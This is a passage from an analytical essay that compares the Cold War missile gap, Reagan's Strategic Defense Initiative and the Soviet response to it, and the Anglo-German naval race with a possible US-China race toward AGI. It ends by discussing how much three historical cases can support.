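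The Air Force continued to disagree. Its intelligence chief gave four reasons in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). One was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" showed it must have many missiles. Anyone who reasons this way will take a rival's bluff as proof of its strength. The Air Force also stood to gain a larger share of the defence budget if its estimate was right, much as some AI companies gain from the belief that China is racing.

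Americans responded to the Soviet successes by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Kennedy won the election and, as the National Park Service notes, backed the Minuteman missile. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The US ICBM Programme*, a less authoritative source, the United States deployed 800 missiles of the first version from 1962 onwards. If that is right, it did so after its own analysts had concluded that there was no missile gap. The Soviet boasts may have helped to start programmes that continued after Americans stopped believing the boasts, although new Soviet missiles were also on the way and Washington had other reasons to want a large force.

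Khrushchev gained little from his boasts. In late 1958 he set a six-month deadline for a German peace treaty on his own terms, but his campaign over Berlin faded in 1959 when NATO stood together, even though his boasts were still widely believed. By the autumn of 1961, when Berlin was in crisis again, the Americans knew he was bluffing.

Bird and Bird, like Thielmann, blame the missile gap on Soviet secrecy and deception, poor intelligence, and Americans who stood to gain from a larger threat, and do not explain it in Jervis's terms. The American response resembles half of a spiral, because a Soviet claim made Americans afraid and they then built weapons. In Berlin, however, NATO stood firm, as the deterrence model would advise, and this worked. By October 1963 American analysts thought Moscow was building its forces mainly to support its policies and deter the West, not to launch a deliberate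 attack. Khrushchev may therefore have exaggerated because he was weak, but to Washington he looked like a strong and greedy rival.

### Reagan's missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed "Star Wars", to intercept Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. This is the closest of the three cases to the claim that AGI would be decisive, because a working shield would have let the United States attack without fearing retaliation. Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of wanting this. But the United States never built the system, and at the time it was still studying lasers, interceptors and satellites that might not have worked.

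Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) argue that it helped to win the Cold War because Soviet leaders realised that their economy could not support another technological race and so made concessions. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that it had played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The order of events gives this argument some support. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, but it withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. A year later it dropped its objections to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

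In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, Pavel Podvig tested this account against Soviet documents, chiefly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. He found that Soviet military and industrial planners took little account of SDI until about 1985. Moscow returned to arms talks after an agreement in November 1984, but its main positions had not changed since 1983, whereas the Americans had agreed to discuss space weapons. Podvig found no sign that Moscow ever considered giving up missiles in exchange for limits on SDI.

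The Soviet defence industry saw an opportunity in the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Scientists whom the government had asked to study laser and other beam weapons had concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The industry still proposed a large programme to match SDI, and the leadership approved it in July 1985. Two years later the leadership approved a different response, which relied on cheaper ways to defeat an American missile defence.

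| Programme | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| D-20, July 1985 | Missile defence from the ground | Slowed from 1987; Moscow's system, begun earlier, continued |
| SK-1000, July 1985 | Space-based defence and attacks on satellites | Work on the Skif laser stopped by September 1987; laser and beam research apparently ended |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), mid-1987 | Help missiles to get through a defence | Mostly remained a contingency plan |
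| Kontseptsiya-R, mid-1987 | Destroy the defence's satellites | One weapon entered service in 1991 and left it in 1993 |

Most of the projects in the 1985 package were older than SDI. The Skif laser, for example, dated from 1976. Industry put existing projects under the new headings, and Podvig suspects it did so partly to protect their funding. He therefore doubts that the response added much to the burden on the Soviet economy.

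Soviet priorities for Skif changed between 1985 and 1987. In 1985 industry received orders to launch a test spacecraft quickly, even if it was little more than a model. After Reykjavik, Soviet leaders worried that weapons tests in orbit would weaken their case against SDI, and in February 1987 they cancelled the experiments that most resembled such tests. The spacecraft took off that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error.

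The new plans were much less ambitious. Engineers proposed missiles that burned out sooner, rotated to spread a laser's heat, or released warheads that were harder to track. One design gave a missile as many as ten second stages, which would separate early in flight and present the defence with more targets. Podvig thinks these plans made Soviet leaders confident that they could defeat the shield, so they were willing to reduce their missiles even though Reagan had not given up SDI.

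Podvig relies heavily on one collection of documents, which may reveal more about the defence industry than about Mikhail Gorbachev's private thoughts. Defenders of the pressure argument could say that fear of American technology encouraged Gorbachev's wider reforms, an influence that would leave few traces in documents about missiles. But Podvig also finds that Soviet officials gave little attention to moving resources from military to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions on SDI. His evidence counts strongly against the claim that SDI forced Moscow to return to talks or cut its missiles, and less strongly against the claim that it had a more general influence.

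The Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) shows how pressure can strengthen a rival's hardliners. In 1985, Soviet leaders who feared that missile defences would be destabilising had no alternative to offer, so the defence industry got what it wanted. They gained an alternative once Washington and Moscow were negotiating seriously. Podvig thinks that SDI encouraged those who benefited from confrontation and that dialogue weakened them.

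In a smaller episode, the Soviet Union announced in August 1983 that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. The United States tested its own system twice in 1984, and two weeks after the second test Moscow ordered a similar weapon, to be launched from a fighter aircraft. The Americans were already developing their weapon before the moratorium, and the Soviet Union had deployed one in the early 1970s, so a halt would have left Moscow ahead. As with Haldane's proposals, the state that was behind had little reason to accept a pause that would preserve its rival's lead. The Americans therefore had a reason to keep testing even if they did not take the moratorium for weakness, as the deterrence model might suggest they did.

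### Comparing the cases with AGI

The table compares the three cases with AGI on the points that matter most for how a rival reacts.

| | Could the rival see and count it? | Did the rival believe the claim? | Did the lead produce coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval race | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Missile gap | Not until 1961 | Yes, widely | No |
| SDI | The research, but not how well it would work | Partly, then less | Disputed |
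| AGI | Chips and data centres, but capability only poorly | Unclear in Beijing | Not yet tested |

Ships were easy to count, which did not prevent a naval race between Britain and Germany but did let observers in both countries see that Britain was winning. The worst panic, in 1909, was about ships that Germany might be building in secret. Satellites ended fears of a missile gap because launch sites are large and fixed. Satellites could also help monitor AI data centres, but they cannot photograph a better algorithm or an unreleased model.

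AGI is therefore more like SDI. Anyone could read about SDI research, but nobody knew whether the system would work. Soviet leaders could consult their own scientists, who had worked on similar weapons. Chinese leaders can do the same, since Chinese laboratories are probably only months behind American ones and have a good idea of what the next models might do. Their scientists' advice would be less useful if a leading American company kept its best systems secret and used them to speed up its own research.

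Rivals reacted more strongly when they believed a claim of decisive advantage. Americans who believed Khrushchev's claims wanted many more missiles, while Soviet leaders became calmer about SDI as they grew confident that they could defeat it. Fearon's argument about nuclear countermeasures could reassure Beijing in the same way, but only as long as Chinese leaders believed the countermeasures would work.

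The Soviet response also shows that a rival can react to a technology it fears without copying it. China might answer an American AGI project with more missiles or new ways to attack satellites and data centres, rather than race to AGI itself. Analysts who looked only for a Chinese AGI project would miss the spiral. But more Chinese missiles would not prove a spiral, because China has other reasons to want them.

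Neither Tirpitz nor Khrushchev turned a claimed or expected advantage into major concessions, and it is doubtful that Reagan did. But none of the three states had the decisive advantage it claimed or sought. Tirpitz's fleet was always smaller than Britain's, Khrushchev had only a handful of launchers, and Reagan had only a research programme. The cases are useful evidence about the years before AGI, when governments must react to forecasts and boasts. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if one state really could disarm another, because that state might not need its rival to believe anything.

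### What three cases can support

In all three cases the rival started or expanded weapons programmes, but three cases are too few to establish that claims of decisive advantage usually provoke a build-up. Even if only half of all such claims provoked one, three picked at random would all do so one time in eight.

These cases are famous because they led to races, so they are not a random sample. Jervis warns that historians and political scientists study conflict more than peaceful relations. If half of all claims provoked a build-up, and those claims were ten times as likely to become well known as the ones rivals ignored, a well-known case would have a 10 in 11 chance of involving a build-up. Three well-known cases would then all involve one about 75 per cent of the time. A better test would include forgotten boasts, and real leads such as the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945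 to 1949.

The cases are not fully independent either. Two involve the same pair of states within thirty years, and Soviet and American leaders in the 1980s had learned from the earlier episode. The cases also differ from the present in ways that could matter. Britain and Germany had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union and the United States traded far less with each other than China and the United States do now.

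The cases are better for disproving strong claims than for establishing general ones. A single case is enough to show that a claimed lead does not always make a rival give in, and both the naval race and the missile gap show this. SDI shows that a rival's alarm can fade while the programme that caused it continues. The cases are much weaker evidence about restraint, because only the anti-satellite moratorium includes a clear example of the leading state simply holding back.
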